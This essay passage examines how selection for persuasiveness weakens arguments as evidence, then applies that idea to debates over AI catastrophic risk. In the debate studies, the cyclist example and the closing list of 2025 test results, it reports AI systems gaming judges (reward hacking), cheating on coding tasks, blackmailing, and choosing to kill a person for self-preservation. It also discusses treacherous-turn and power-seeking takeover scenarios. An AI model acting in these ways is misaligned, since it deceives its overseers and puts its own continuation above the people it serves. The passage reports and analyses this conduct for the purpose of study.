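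Disagreements of this kind are sometimes less fixed. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. But many of these scholars had run studies together, which gave them new evidence to respond to. The participants in the AI project had mostly arguments to respond to, and the skeptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real AI systems would persuade them more.

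The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, with answers known by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated progress in AI. Most of the skeptics in the later project were superforecasters from this tournament, so their low estimates of the danger may partly come from expecting slower progress.

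Faster progress alone probably won't bring the two groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues had participants look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

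## How much less should one trust an argument because it has been selected?

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a coin that is equally likely to be weighted to land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. A friend flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky shows that this same report can support almost any belief about the coin, depending on how the friend chose which flips to mention.

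If the friend picked those three flips before seeing how they landed, there is an 89% chance that the coin favors heads. If the friend listed every flip that came up heads, the other seven were tails, and the chance is 6%. If the friend wanted the coin to seem to favor heads, and would have mentioned three heads whenever there were at least three, the chance is 59%.

Hearing a popular argument is often much like listening to the friend who reports only the coin flips that land heads. People hear a version that worked and don't hear about the ones that failed.

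### Counting the attempts

A simple model shows how much the failures matter, though its numbers are only illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. In the model, a hearer can't check the arguments for a conclusion but can tell whether one seems compelling. An argument picked at random seems compelling 10% of the time if its conclusion is true and 2% of the time if it is false. It is therefore five times as likely to seem compelling if its conclusion is true, which is a likelihood ratio of 5. A hearer who gave the conclusion a 10% chance before hearing a compelling argument picked this way should give it 36% afterward.

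Now let people try *n* independent arguments for the conclusion and pass on a compelling one if they find any. All *n* attempts fail with probability 0.9ⁿ if the conclusion is true and 0.98ⁿ if it is false, so the likelihood ratio for hearing a compelling argument is:

(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

| Arguments tried | Chance of finding a compelling one if the conclusion is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
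|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 3.6 | 28% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% | 1.56 | 15% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 98% | 1.02 | 10% |

After 200 attempts, people would almost certainly have found a compelling argument whether or not the conclusion was true, so the argument is almost no evidence for the conclusion. Someone who can't check an argument should therefore trust it less if it was selected from many attempts, even if the wording is identical. Their belief in the conclusion should rise to 36% if the argument was the first one anybody tried, but only to 15% if it was the best of 50.

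The ratio never falls below 1, however many arguments people try. Selection can cancel the support an argument seemed to give, but it can't turn the argument into evidence against its conclusion. Someone who raised their confidence in the conclusion from 10% to 36% and then learns about the other 49 attempts should lower it to 15%, and has no reason to go below 10%.

A failed search is much more informative. If people try 50 arguments and none is compelling, the likelihood ratio is about 0.014, and belief falls from 10% to about 0.16%. So when well-funded advocates have worked on a case for years and it is still weak, the weakness counts heavily against their conclusion, but only if they actually searched for better arguments. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about evolution, writing that people can't really trust the theory until they have listened to creationists for five minutes.

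Khan and colleagues' experiment with debates about an unread story, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), included a test much like this model. A language model argued for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. It wrote several versions of its argument, and another model that hadn't read the story picked the most convincing. As the number of versions increased, the advocates for wrong answers gained more than the advocates for right ones, and the judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so selection improved those arguments less. The same thing happens in the table, where the chance of finding a compelling argument for a true conclusion soon gets close to 100%, and the gap narrows as the chance for a false one keeps rising.

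### Related attempts and unknown numbers

Fifty versions of an argument are rarely fifty independent attempts. If they are five basic arguments, each worded ten ways, and the wording makes no difference to whether they seem compelling, *n* is really 5. The likelihood ratio is then 4.3, and most of the original support remains. A failed search also becomes less informative, with a ratio of 0.65 instead of 0.014. Rewording does make some arguments more convincing, so the effective *n* is somewhere between 5 and 50.

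Attempts can also be related because some false conclusions are harder to defend than others. The blogger dkl9 (2023) argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that for many false claims, a clever person with ordinary resources can't produce a convincing argument. If that is true of half of all false conclusions, and each argument for the other half has a 4% chance of seeming compelling, the average chance for false conclusions is still 2%. But the likelihood ratio stays at about 2 or higher however long people search, because half of the false conclusions never get a compelling argument. This helps only if true conclusions are easier to defend. If half of the true ones also had no compelling argument to find, the ratio would again fall to about 1.

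Usually nobody knows how many arguments people tried, and it is a mistake to average the likelihood ratios for the different possibilities. Suppose there is an even chance that people tried one argument, for a ratio of 5, or 200, for a ratio of 1.02. The average is about 3, but the correct ratio is only 1.1. A compelling argument is much more likely to turn up after 200 attempts than after one, so hearing one is evidence that people tried many.

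Economists have studied a similar problem with persuaders who hide unfavorable results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a persuader, such as a drug company, that announces one trial publicly and may then run others in private, revealing only the results it likes. If doctors know that the company can run at most three extra trials, it can prove that it has hidden nothing by showing them three extra results, even uninformative ones. If they are unsure how many it can run, they may suspect hidden trials, and the company can become less persuasive. The problem is worse with a popular argument, because no one keeps a record of the versions that failed.

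*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds, in another model of selective reporting, that better evidence partly makes up for this uncertainty. In the model of compelling arguments, a hearer can get a similar benefit from a stricter standard, since selection most weakens arguments that merely sound good. Suppose an argument has a 5% chance of meeting the standard if its conclusion is true and a 0.01% chance if it is false. Even if someone tries 200 arguments to find one that meets the standard, that argument has a likelihood ratio of about 50, enough to raise belief in the conclusion from 10% to 85%.

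### When checking makes the history irrelevant

The model assumes that the hearer can't examine the argument itself. A hearer who can may not need to know its history. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates this with a lawn sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should expect a 9% chance of a slippery sidewalk. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should expect a 90% chance, whether or not they also know that it is night. One fact screens off another when the second adds no evidence once the first is known.

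Yudkowsky argues that an expert's opinion is evidence because experts tend to have seen good arguments, so someone who has the full argument and understands it learns little more from the expert's credentials. Similarly, an argument's history matters because it affects how likely the argument is to be sound. Someone who has confirmed that the premises are true and the conclusion follows doesn't need to estimate that likelihood.

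A proof that a computer has verified is the clearest case. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. If it works correctly, it never accepts a proof of a false theorem, so the 2% in the model becomes zero and it doesn't matter whether the mathematician tried one proof or a million. People still have to check that the theorem as written for the program means what they say it means in English.

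Most arguments are harder to check, and Yudkowsky gives two reasons why authority still counts for something after one has heard the argument. A good expert is more likely to know about counterevidence, and may judge a step using intuitions that took thirty years to develop. The possibility of unknown counterevidence also limits how far checking an argument can replace knowing its history. Someone could confirm from police records that the resident's street had five accidents in six years, and still not know that streets with lower limits have just as many. If that fact made the argument less convincing, retellers would have dropped it, and checking the remaining sentences wouldn't reveal it.

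People may also disagree about what to do when an argument passes a careful check but has a suspicious history. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) illustrates this dispute with an AI agent that judges from a program's source code whether someone could exploit it, then receives a misleading warning that its judgment is unjustified. On "defeat" views, the agent should give up its belief, even though the code supports it. On "level-splitting" views, the code can still justify the belief while the warning justifies doubting that the belief is justified. For a reader evaluating an argument about the distant future, the practical issue is how often their own careful checks have caught mistakes in such arguments. If they don't know, they have little basis for trusting the check over the history.

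### Checkers with the same weaknesses

A check provides less evidence if the checker has the same weaknesses that helped the argument spread. In the model with 50 attempts, belief rose to only 15%. Approval from a reviewer who approves 90% of compelling arguments for true conclusions and 30% of those for false ones would raise it to 34%. A reviewer who likes the same things as earlier hearers might approve 90% and 85%, and then approval would raise belief to only 16%. Hearers who check an argument themselves have the same problem if they mostly notice whether it feels right, because the argument has already passed that test many times.

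For example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model judged its answers correct. The judge never changed, so the first model learned which mistakes the judge missed. As training went on, the judge approved more answers, but fewer of them were right.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the model to argue against its own solutions too, with the judge reading both sides. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's answers peaked at 74.7% correct, compared with 72.6% without a critic. But when critiques could be any length, they grew longer, and the judge soon sided with them against almost every solution because it was biased toward long text. Criticism can also be selected for persuasiveness, so a popular refutation needs as much checking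 as a popular argument.

Reading an advocate's case can also change how a judge checks an answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), false approvals made up at least 70% of AI judges' errors in 14 of 20 combinations of conditions. Judges who read only one side's case tended to accept a plausible story, while those who read no case tried to work out the answer themselves and sometimes rejected a correct answer because they had made a mistake. A reader who works on a problem before reading the popular argument about it may make similar mistakes, but not the ones that the argument was selected to exploit.

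People who can't work out an answer themselves judge better after hearing both sides than after hearing only one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked nonexperts about little-known scientific developments. Accuracy went from 51% to 49% after a conversation with an AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong. Among those who read a debate between two AIs, it rose from 41% to 58%, which is still not far above guessing. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, accuracy went from 61% to 60% after one-sided advice and from 63% to 70% after a debate. The researchers in both studies assigned advocates to true and false answers alike, so having an advocate was no evidence that an answer was true. Under those conditions, one-sided arguments did not improve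 people's accuracy on average, much as the model predicts for a long search.

### The genetic fallacy

Many logic textbooks would call all of this the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany had an early public smoking ban, and when other countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry brought up this history. This was a bad argument because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful.

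Boudry thinks origins are informative when such evidence is missing. People at a séance may feel that a cup is spelling out messages on a Ouija board without anyone pushing it. Psychologists attribute the cup's motion to tiny muscle movements that people don't notice making. This explanation removes the main reason to think a ghost moved the cup, though it doesn't strictly prove that there are no ghosts.

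Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why a belief's origin can more easily show that it is true than that it is false. If a belief came from someone seeing a cat on a mat in good light, it is probably true. If it came from a toy that gives random yes-or-no answers, it has no support, but the toy is right half the time. To conclude that the belief is false, one would need a source that is usually wrong, and such sources are rare. The same holds in the model, where even the longest search leaves a likelihood ratio just above 1.

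So if an argument was selected for persuasiveness, we can treat its persuasiveness as weak evidence, but it is a fallacy to infer that its conclusion is false. Klement also describes a common kind of reasoning that makes origins relevant from the start. People often infer that a belief is probably true because its truth best explains why others hold it. Anyone who says that so many intelligent people can't be wrong is reasoning this way, and selection is a fair reply because it is another explanation for their agreement.

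The reply no longer applies when there is direct evidence. In his 2008 essay *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky discusses the chemist August Kekulé, who said that he first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Dreams are a poor source of chemistry, but experiments have since confirmed the structure, so the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky's rule is that technical arguments, where they exist, take priority over speculation about motives.

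### Would this undermine nearly every belief?

If having spread were enough to discredit an argument, people would have to doubt every widespread belief, including the multiplication table. The problem is especially serious for reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified only if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. On their view, if all beliefs come from cultural selection and selection doesn't reliably produce true beliefs, no one is justified in believing anything, including that cultural selection exists.

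However, selection is sometimes reliable. A bread recipe may spread because people who follow it get good bread, and people drop bad recipes after a few tries. In the model, this is a case where hardly any false claims seem compelling, so a long search does little to reduce how much one should trust the result. A history of selection is worrying only if it includes many attempts and false versions could easily have survived. Showing this takes evidence about the particular argument, such as whether people who repeated it would have found out if they were wrong.

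Katia Vavova reaches a similar answer to a broader problem in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016). The paper starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements whose truth also depends on facts, while people who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen because where he had studied was no reason to think the distinction was sound.

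One response is that anyone with good reasons for a belief can ignore how they came to hold it and consider themselves lucky. Vavova replies that someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine. Vavova thinks learning about an influence should change someone's mind when it is evidence that they have made an error, and otherwise need not. Every belief has influences, but most of them, unlike hypnosis, aren't evidence of error.

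Yudkowsky also warns that people who know a subject well have probably heard their own side's best arguments already, so learning that an opponent has been selective gives them no reason to imagine further evidence in their own favor. They still have to deal with the facts the opponent mentioned. Selection should worry people most when they are new to a subject and have heard only one side.

### Applying the thesis to itself

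The idea that arguments are selected for persuasiveness is appealing for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. The stories that come with it are amusing, and people who know it can feel less gullible than others and dismiss a popular argument without answering it. They can also reply to any criticism by saying that the critic's objections must have been selected too. Conspiracy theorists protect their beliefs in the same way when they explain away contrary evidence by citing the conspirators' power.

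The thesis can apply to itself without contradiction. If an argument's spread is weak evidence that it is sound, then the spread of this thesis is weak evidence too, and anyone who accepts it should want better reasons than its popularity. Readers can get better reasons for some parts by checking them. The Price equation is an identity that anyone can derive, and the arithmetic in the table takes a few minutes with a calculator. Once readers have checked these parts, how they spread is no further reason to trust or doubt them.

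The stories are more suspect, because a writer who wants to show that retelling distorts arguments will choose the most persuasive examples, such as Lorenz's butterfly, and leave out the arguments that people have repeated accurately for decades. Such examples show that distortion happens, but not how often. Applying the thesis to a particular public dispute is riskier still, because the person applying it usually has an opinion about who is right.

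People often reject what others say by attributing biases to them, which Ballantyne (2015) calls debunking in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*. They risk doing this mainly to people they disagree with. Suppose two opposing arguments each have a likelihood ratio of 5 at first hearing, and each is the best of 50 attempts. A neutral person should stay at 50% whether they correct for this selection in both arguments or neither, because the two cancel out. If they correct only the argument they dislike, reducing its ratio to 1.56, they will wrongly end up 76% confident in the other side, even though their criticisms of that argument were right.

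### Signs that selection has favored persuasion

Four signs can help show whether an argument spread more because it is persuasive than because it is true, provided people look for them on every side of a dispute. Each sign can have other explanations, so it should change someone's mind only a little. For example, a sign that appears in 80% of arguments that spread this way and 50% of other arguments has a likelihood ratio of 1.6. The signs are evidence only about how the argument spread. Even if an argument shows all four, there may be a sound argument for the same conclusion that few people have heard.

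**Popular versions of arguments differ from those specialists judge strongest.** If hearers mostly selected for soundness, the best-known version of an argument should be close to the one experts would choose. People who retold the butterfly example dropped the point that a flap that could cause a storm could equally prevent one. But popular versions are also shorter because most people can't follow the mathematics, and good teachers simplify too. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay about authority, Robin Hanson suggested another reason, which is that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Simplification is more suspicious when the popular version supports a stronger conclusion than the specialists' version does.

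**The reasons change while the conclusion stays.** When people lose a reason for a belief, they should become less confident until they find another. Someone who started at 10% and heard two independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would reach 74%. If one argument failed, they should fall back to 36%. Advocates who stay just as confident while one reason after another fails probably didn't believe the conclusion because of those reasons. Chemists' reasons for believing in the benzene ring also changed completely after Kekulé's dream, but that was because they found much better ones. It helps to know whether the new reasons arrived before the old ones failed or only when somebody needed a replacement.

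**Refuted versions keep circulating.** A refuted argument that still wins converts, like the popular one from Bartlett's memory experiments, must persuade people for some reason other than soundness. But corrections often reach fewer people than the original claim, and any popular conclusion, true or false, will attract some bad arguments from people who haven't heard the replies. Continued circulation is a stronger sign of selection for persuasiveness if well-informed advocates know about a refutation and still use the argument with audiences who don't.

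**The argument is popular where mistakes have no consequences.** Truth has less of an advantage when hearers lose nothing by being wrong, so it is a bad sign if an argument is popular only among people in that position. For example, a claim that a certain diet prevents storm damage to crops might be popular at dinner parties but not among farmers. However, on some subjects hardly anyone loses anything by being wrong, and a popular belief can still be well supported. The age of the universe is one such subject, and the public is right to believe astronomers about it because they have measured it in several ways.

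## Has selection shaped the arguments that AI is dangerous?

AI risk arguments come in many versions, but most share a core. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, discuss reasons to think that AI systems might seek power, that they might obtain it, and that this could lead to catastrophe. With the assumption about ability that these claims rely on, the argument has four premises:

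1. People will build AI systems that plan and act more effectively than people do.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that their makers didn't intend, and will seek power because power helps with almost any goal (an idea called instrumental convergence).
3. Some of them will gain so much power that people can't stop or correct them.
4. Losing control in this way would be catastrophic for humanity.

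Critics who suspect selection usually say that the whole case for AI being dangerous, rather than any one premise, spreads because it is exciting, frightening or flattering to believe.

### The charge

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made this charge in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on the site Idle Words subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He asked whether the idea was "just a memetic hazard". The talk's synopsis, which Boucher reproduces, calls such beliefs "a cognitive hazard that preferentially infects smart people". Cegłowski's main target was a 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an AI able to improve itself could quickly become far more intelligent than humans.

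Cegłowski imagined visitors in funny robes who make an airtight case that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone taking the inside view would weigh their arguments, while someone taking the outside view would notice the robes and the remote compound and not join. Looking at AI risk from the outside, he saw a religion, with a God or Devil that believers would build themselves, four routes to immortality and a constant need for money. He also described a way that selection could favor extreme versions of the argument. He said enthusiasts give more credibility to more outlandish ideas because holding them shows the courage to follow the reasoning to the end.

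The outside view makes sense for someone who can't check an argument, for the same reason that a compelling argument counts for less if it is the best of fifty. But it can only weaken the case for a conclusion, not show that the conclusion is false, since people who warn about real floods also feel urgency and ask for money. Cegłowski made inside arguments too, and at least one of them comes close to supporting the people he was criticizing. He said that people who can't build a secure webcam won't manage to program reliable ethics into a self-improving machine, which is close to what the worriers say. In a reply from MIRI, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, Gray (2017) discussed whether the core idea was right before discussing the structure of such debates.

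In his 2016 talk, Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the line but left out "given our current technology". Those words hardly mattered in 2016, but they did by 2026, because companies were regularly testing their models for deception.

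Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, offers a more sympathetic version of the charge. In 2011, Valentine joined the community around LessWrong, a web forum where many AI risk arguments developed, and accepts that AI is a real concern. In Valentine's account, some people carry an early pain that they can't see directly, and it affects how they see the world. When they meet, they confirm one another's horror and describe the danger in ever more frightening ways. They feel heard for a while, but the pain remains, so they begin again. Their minds may then be choosing what to say "for effect, not for truth".

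Valentine admits that if nothing like this is happening, that might be hard to prove. Some people who expect AI to wipe out humanity say they feel no such terror. Valentine did propose that people reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 still felt much as it had in 2025. The first commenter to reply objected that this would test the wrong prediction, because most people they knew with short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period.

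Another suggestion, sometimes attributed to the economist Tyler Cowen, is that AI risk attracts believers by offering secret insight into something with enormous stakes. *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (New Savanna, 2023) quotes a December 2022 talk in which Cowen called it an interesting question, "historically, sociologically", why this worry had become intertwined with the rest of effective altruism, a movement that also funds work against malaria. He was asking why the argument found the audience it did, not saying that secrecy was the attraction. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) describes a podcast in which he argues that the worriers need a more convincing case. Neither remark makes the suggestion about secret insight, so it is better judged without attributing it to him. It was more plausible when few people had heard of AI risk than it is now that bestselling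 books and newspapers discuss it.

People can also gain from spreading fear. *The psychology of AI doom* points out that some companies have used the supposed danger of their technology to interest investors, and that frightening claims are an easy way to get attention. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, daveshap complains that prominent worriers mistook their growing fame for a sign that they were right, when it came from audiences paying more attention to bad news.

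All of these pressures would help the argument spread whether or not it was true, so they are little evidence either way. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) notes that people enjoy apocalyptic stories, but that this has little to do with why climate scientists expect catastrophic events. Most papers in the 1970s predicted warming, even though a coming ice age was supposedly the scientific view at the time. To tell whether AI risk is like climate change in this respect, one has to look at how its arguments have fared, and the four signs of selection are a way to do that.

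### Popular versions and strong ones

Philosophers who take the danger seriously often state it cautiously. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, accept that an AI system might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, much as a state can seek power and still care a little about people in other countries. They say the exact force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI express no such reservations in the best-known popular statement of the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

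The popular version supports a stronger conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that version themselves and appear to believe it, whereas the strong version of Lorenz's butterfly came from people who exaggerated his cautious original when they retold it. If selection was involved, it probably affected which authors became famous more than how anyone worded the argument.

Katja Grace's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (AI Impacts, 2024) reports a small study that tested more directly which versions persuade people. Grace and Nathan Young wrote up ten arguments for AI risk, and about 570 Americans took part in four polls about them, with 500 people in the largest. Each participant gave a probability that advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the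 probability again. Some read a control argument whose only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

In the largest poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. If those shares apply to all 500, chance alone would produce a gap that large between raising and lowering about 6% of the time. Apart from the control, the arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points, from a starting average of 24%. All eleven had average ratings between 2 and 3. The music argument ranked third in how compelling people found it, but third from last at raising estimates.

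The most effective arguments described familiar human problems getting out of hand: people with much more power might choose terrible futures, AI might help people make catastrophic tools, or events might move too fast for human control. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent or a second intelligent species came next. The arguments Grace and Young had thought weakest, such as the one that AI systems are powerful black boxes, were roughly the least effective.

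An appeal to expert opinion did worst, although Grace notes that people constantly use it in public. If public debate had strongly favored arguments that persuade strangers, this one should have become rare. However, it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, and a commenter suggested that people who started with a higher estimate may have moved toward that number. Someone at 24% would have a good reason to lower their estimate after learning what experts think, so the argument may have been informative even though it looked unpersuasive.

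Counterarguments made a larger difference. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments to each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The arguments' small effect therefore seems to depend on readers not seeing a reply, and people usually hear retold arguments without one. This doesn't show that the replies were good. The commenter proposed following each counterargument with a response, to learn whether people react to what it says or just to its presence.

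Grace calls the polls small and scrappy, with no careful error checking. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints about the funding and question framing of a different AI Impacts survey, but a bias toward alarm is unlikely to explain results that make the arguments look this weak. If the arguments differ as little in their effect on strangers as the polls suggest, selection among them would be slow. Selection could still be strong among LessWrong readers, whose tastes may be very different.

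### Reasons that changed

Bostrom's book built a detailed case around a scenario in which a single AI system jumps suddenly from modest ability to superintelligence. Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) how much of the case depended on that jump. The jump would let one system gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and would rule out fixing mistakes by trial and error. It would also make a "treacherous turn" likely, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong.

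Later arguments dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI progress. Paul Christiano and Grace argued that badly aligned AI could gradually push human values aside even if progress was smooth, though they seemed unsure whether to call this an existential risk. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski found that these arguments were generally less detailed than the early ones, and that it often wasn't clear which argument motivated people.

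Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same institute, went through the classic arguments step by step in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). He objects to the inference that because most possible goals would make an AI dangerous, the AI people build will probably be dangerous. Most possible ways to build an airplane leave at least one window open, he says, but nobody should predict that airplanes will fly with open windows. The prediction should depend on whether the process that produces the technology favors safe designs.

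Garfinkel compared his position to finding a gap in a mathematical proof, where the theorem may still be true but the proof doesn't establish it. He had once found the classic arguments convincing, but his estimate of the chance of an existential accident had since fallen roughly tenfold. The newer arguments seemed more plausible to him but rested on "a couple of blog posts", too little to justify the millions of dollars and many career changes that people were devoting to the field. He still favored expanding the field, because AI will probably become extremely powerful and already has known safety problems.

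The usual defense is that reasons should change as the technology does. One test is whether the objection that displaced an argument relied on facts nobody had when the argument was new. Garfinkel also doubted that human preferences would be as hard for machines to learn as the classic arguments assumed, since machine learning had produced systems that recognize faces and fly helicopters without anyone writing down exact rules. Progress in AI made that objection much stronger, so the defense works in this case.

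It works less well for the sudden jump. Garfinkel says in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that Christiano's influential 2018 criticism could just as easily have appeared in the mid-2000s. The economist Robin Hanson had argued for gradual progress in a long exchange with Yudkowsky in 2008, six years before Bostrom's book. Garfinkel felt that "something went wrong, epistemically", though he wasn't sure what. People had apparently accepted the jump for years without examining it closely, as one would expect if an argument had spread mainly because it was convincing.

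Part of the shift may have a more innocent explanation. A commenter on Adamczewski's summary pointed out that some people surely worried about misuse of AI in 2010 but weren't yet members of the community. If they joined later, the community's reasons changed without any member changing theirs. Another commenter thought many members had never considered a sudden jump likely, only likely enough to prepare for.

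The direction of the change is evidence against Cegłowski's mechanism. If enthusiasts gave the most credit to the most outlandish ideas, the later arguments should have been more extreme, but they were mostly milder, and the non-alignment ones rarely involved existential harm. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human ...* describes a later shift among longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, away from human extinction and toward dangers such as extreme concentration of power. The post suggests that alignment now looks more promising, but also that the shift has plausible sociological causes, so it expresses uncertainty about how much the shift should change anyone's mind.

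### What could count against it?

Yudkowsky and Soares's book still relies on a sharp divide between an AI too weak to kill everyone and one that could succeed. Once an AI crosses that divide, every safety method has to work on the first real try. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is a wide range in between. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They argue that AI systems in a similar position would give people time to notice and correct problems.

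Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer, so this isn't a case of a refuted argument that keeps circulating. They write that if people tried to enslave dragons, it wouldn't matter how slowly the dragons grew up, because the adults would roast their owners anyway. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can know this about imaginary animals. The disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker systems will still apply to stronger ones, and neither the Microsoft example nor the dragon analogy can settle it.

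The more serious charge, from Barnett and colleagues, is that nothing could refute the book's theory. They founded the AI company Mechanize and say critics accuse them of endangering the world with their work. They argue that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this friendly behavior because developers trained the systems to show it. Yet they cite cases of blackmail and cheating as what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues say these behaviors are recognizably human, and they compare the book's method to theology.

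A theory can legitimately gain more support from bad behavior than it loses from good behavior. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of catching a model misbehaving if the theory is true, and a 1% chance if the rival theory is true. A bad result then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in the theory's favor. A good result has a ratio of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so it takes about 24 independent good results to cancel one bad one. But if Yudkowsky and Soares gave good behavior no weight, they couldn't treat bad behavior as support. They call good behavior noisy evidence, which is a weaker claim than saying it isn't evidence. Millions of friendly conversations also aren't millions of independent tests, because the same training produced the behavior in all of them.

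Several people responded to the essay in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader had reposted it. One argued that the dangerous behavior might not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence today isn't decisive and arguments from logic still count. Another thought the dispute over alien drives missed the point, since a person who suddenly became superintelligent would also be dangerous. That is a good defense of AI risk arguments in general, but as another commenter pointed out, it gives up a claim central to Yudkowsky and Soares's version.

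Another comment disputed whether Yudkowsky or MIRI deserves credit for predicting how current systems misbehave. In a 1998 experiment, before MIRI existed, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a target but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. The example weakens the case for trusting particular forecasters, but it is also evidence that AI systems can learn something other than what their designers wanted.

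Refuting an argument also takes people willing to try. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* says that "We have no good critics", because prominent skeptics in machine learning found the arguments too obviously wrong to be worth much time. Garfinkel said much the same about the reception of Bostrom's book, with Hanson and Grace as exceptions. He noted that critics often asked why such a clever machine would do something as stupid as turning the world into paper clips, an objection Bostrom had already answered in the book. Cegłowski and Cowen both mention the paper clips in their talks, so skeptics have helped spread the image.

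### Who loses by being wrong?

If someone forecasts a catastrophe in 2040, nothing that happens this year can prove them wrong, or prove wrong the people who hear the forecast. This makes it easy for a bad argument to last. But the same is true of any forecast about a distant event, and it would be true here even if the danger were real.

People have left other careers to work on AI safety, which suggests that they sincerely believe AI is dangerous. But if they are wrong, they may not find out. A farmer who follows bad advice finds out at harvest, while someone who spends ten years preventing a disaster that was never coming may see its absence as success. Valentine makes a related point about forecasts that change what they predict. If a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress turns out wrong, its supporters can say that the warning worked.

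People who use current AI systems can soon find out whether narrower claims about how those systems behave are true, so a mistaken claim of this kind is unlikely to last as long as a mistaken forecast about 2040. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares cite an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, which users could notice for themselves.

### Evidence from tests

Test results don't become more or less accurate when an argument about them spreads. Barnett and colleagues quote a list from Yudkowsky and Soares's online appendix that includes some of the best-known results from 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail and left itself messages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and several companies' models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic had invented.

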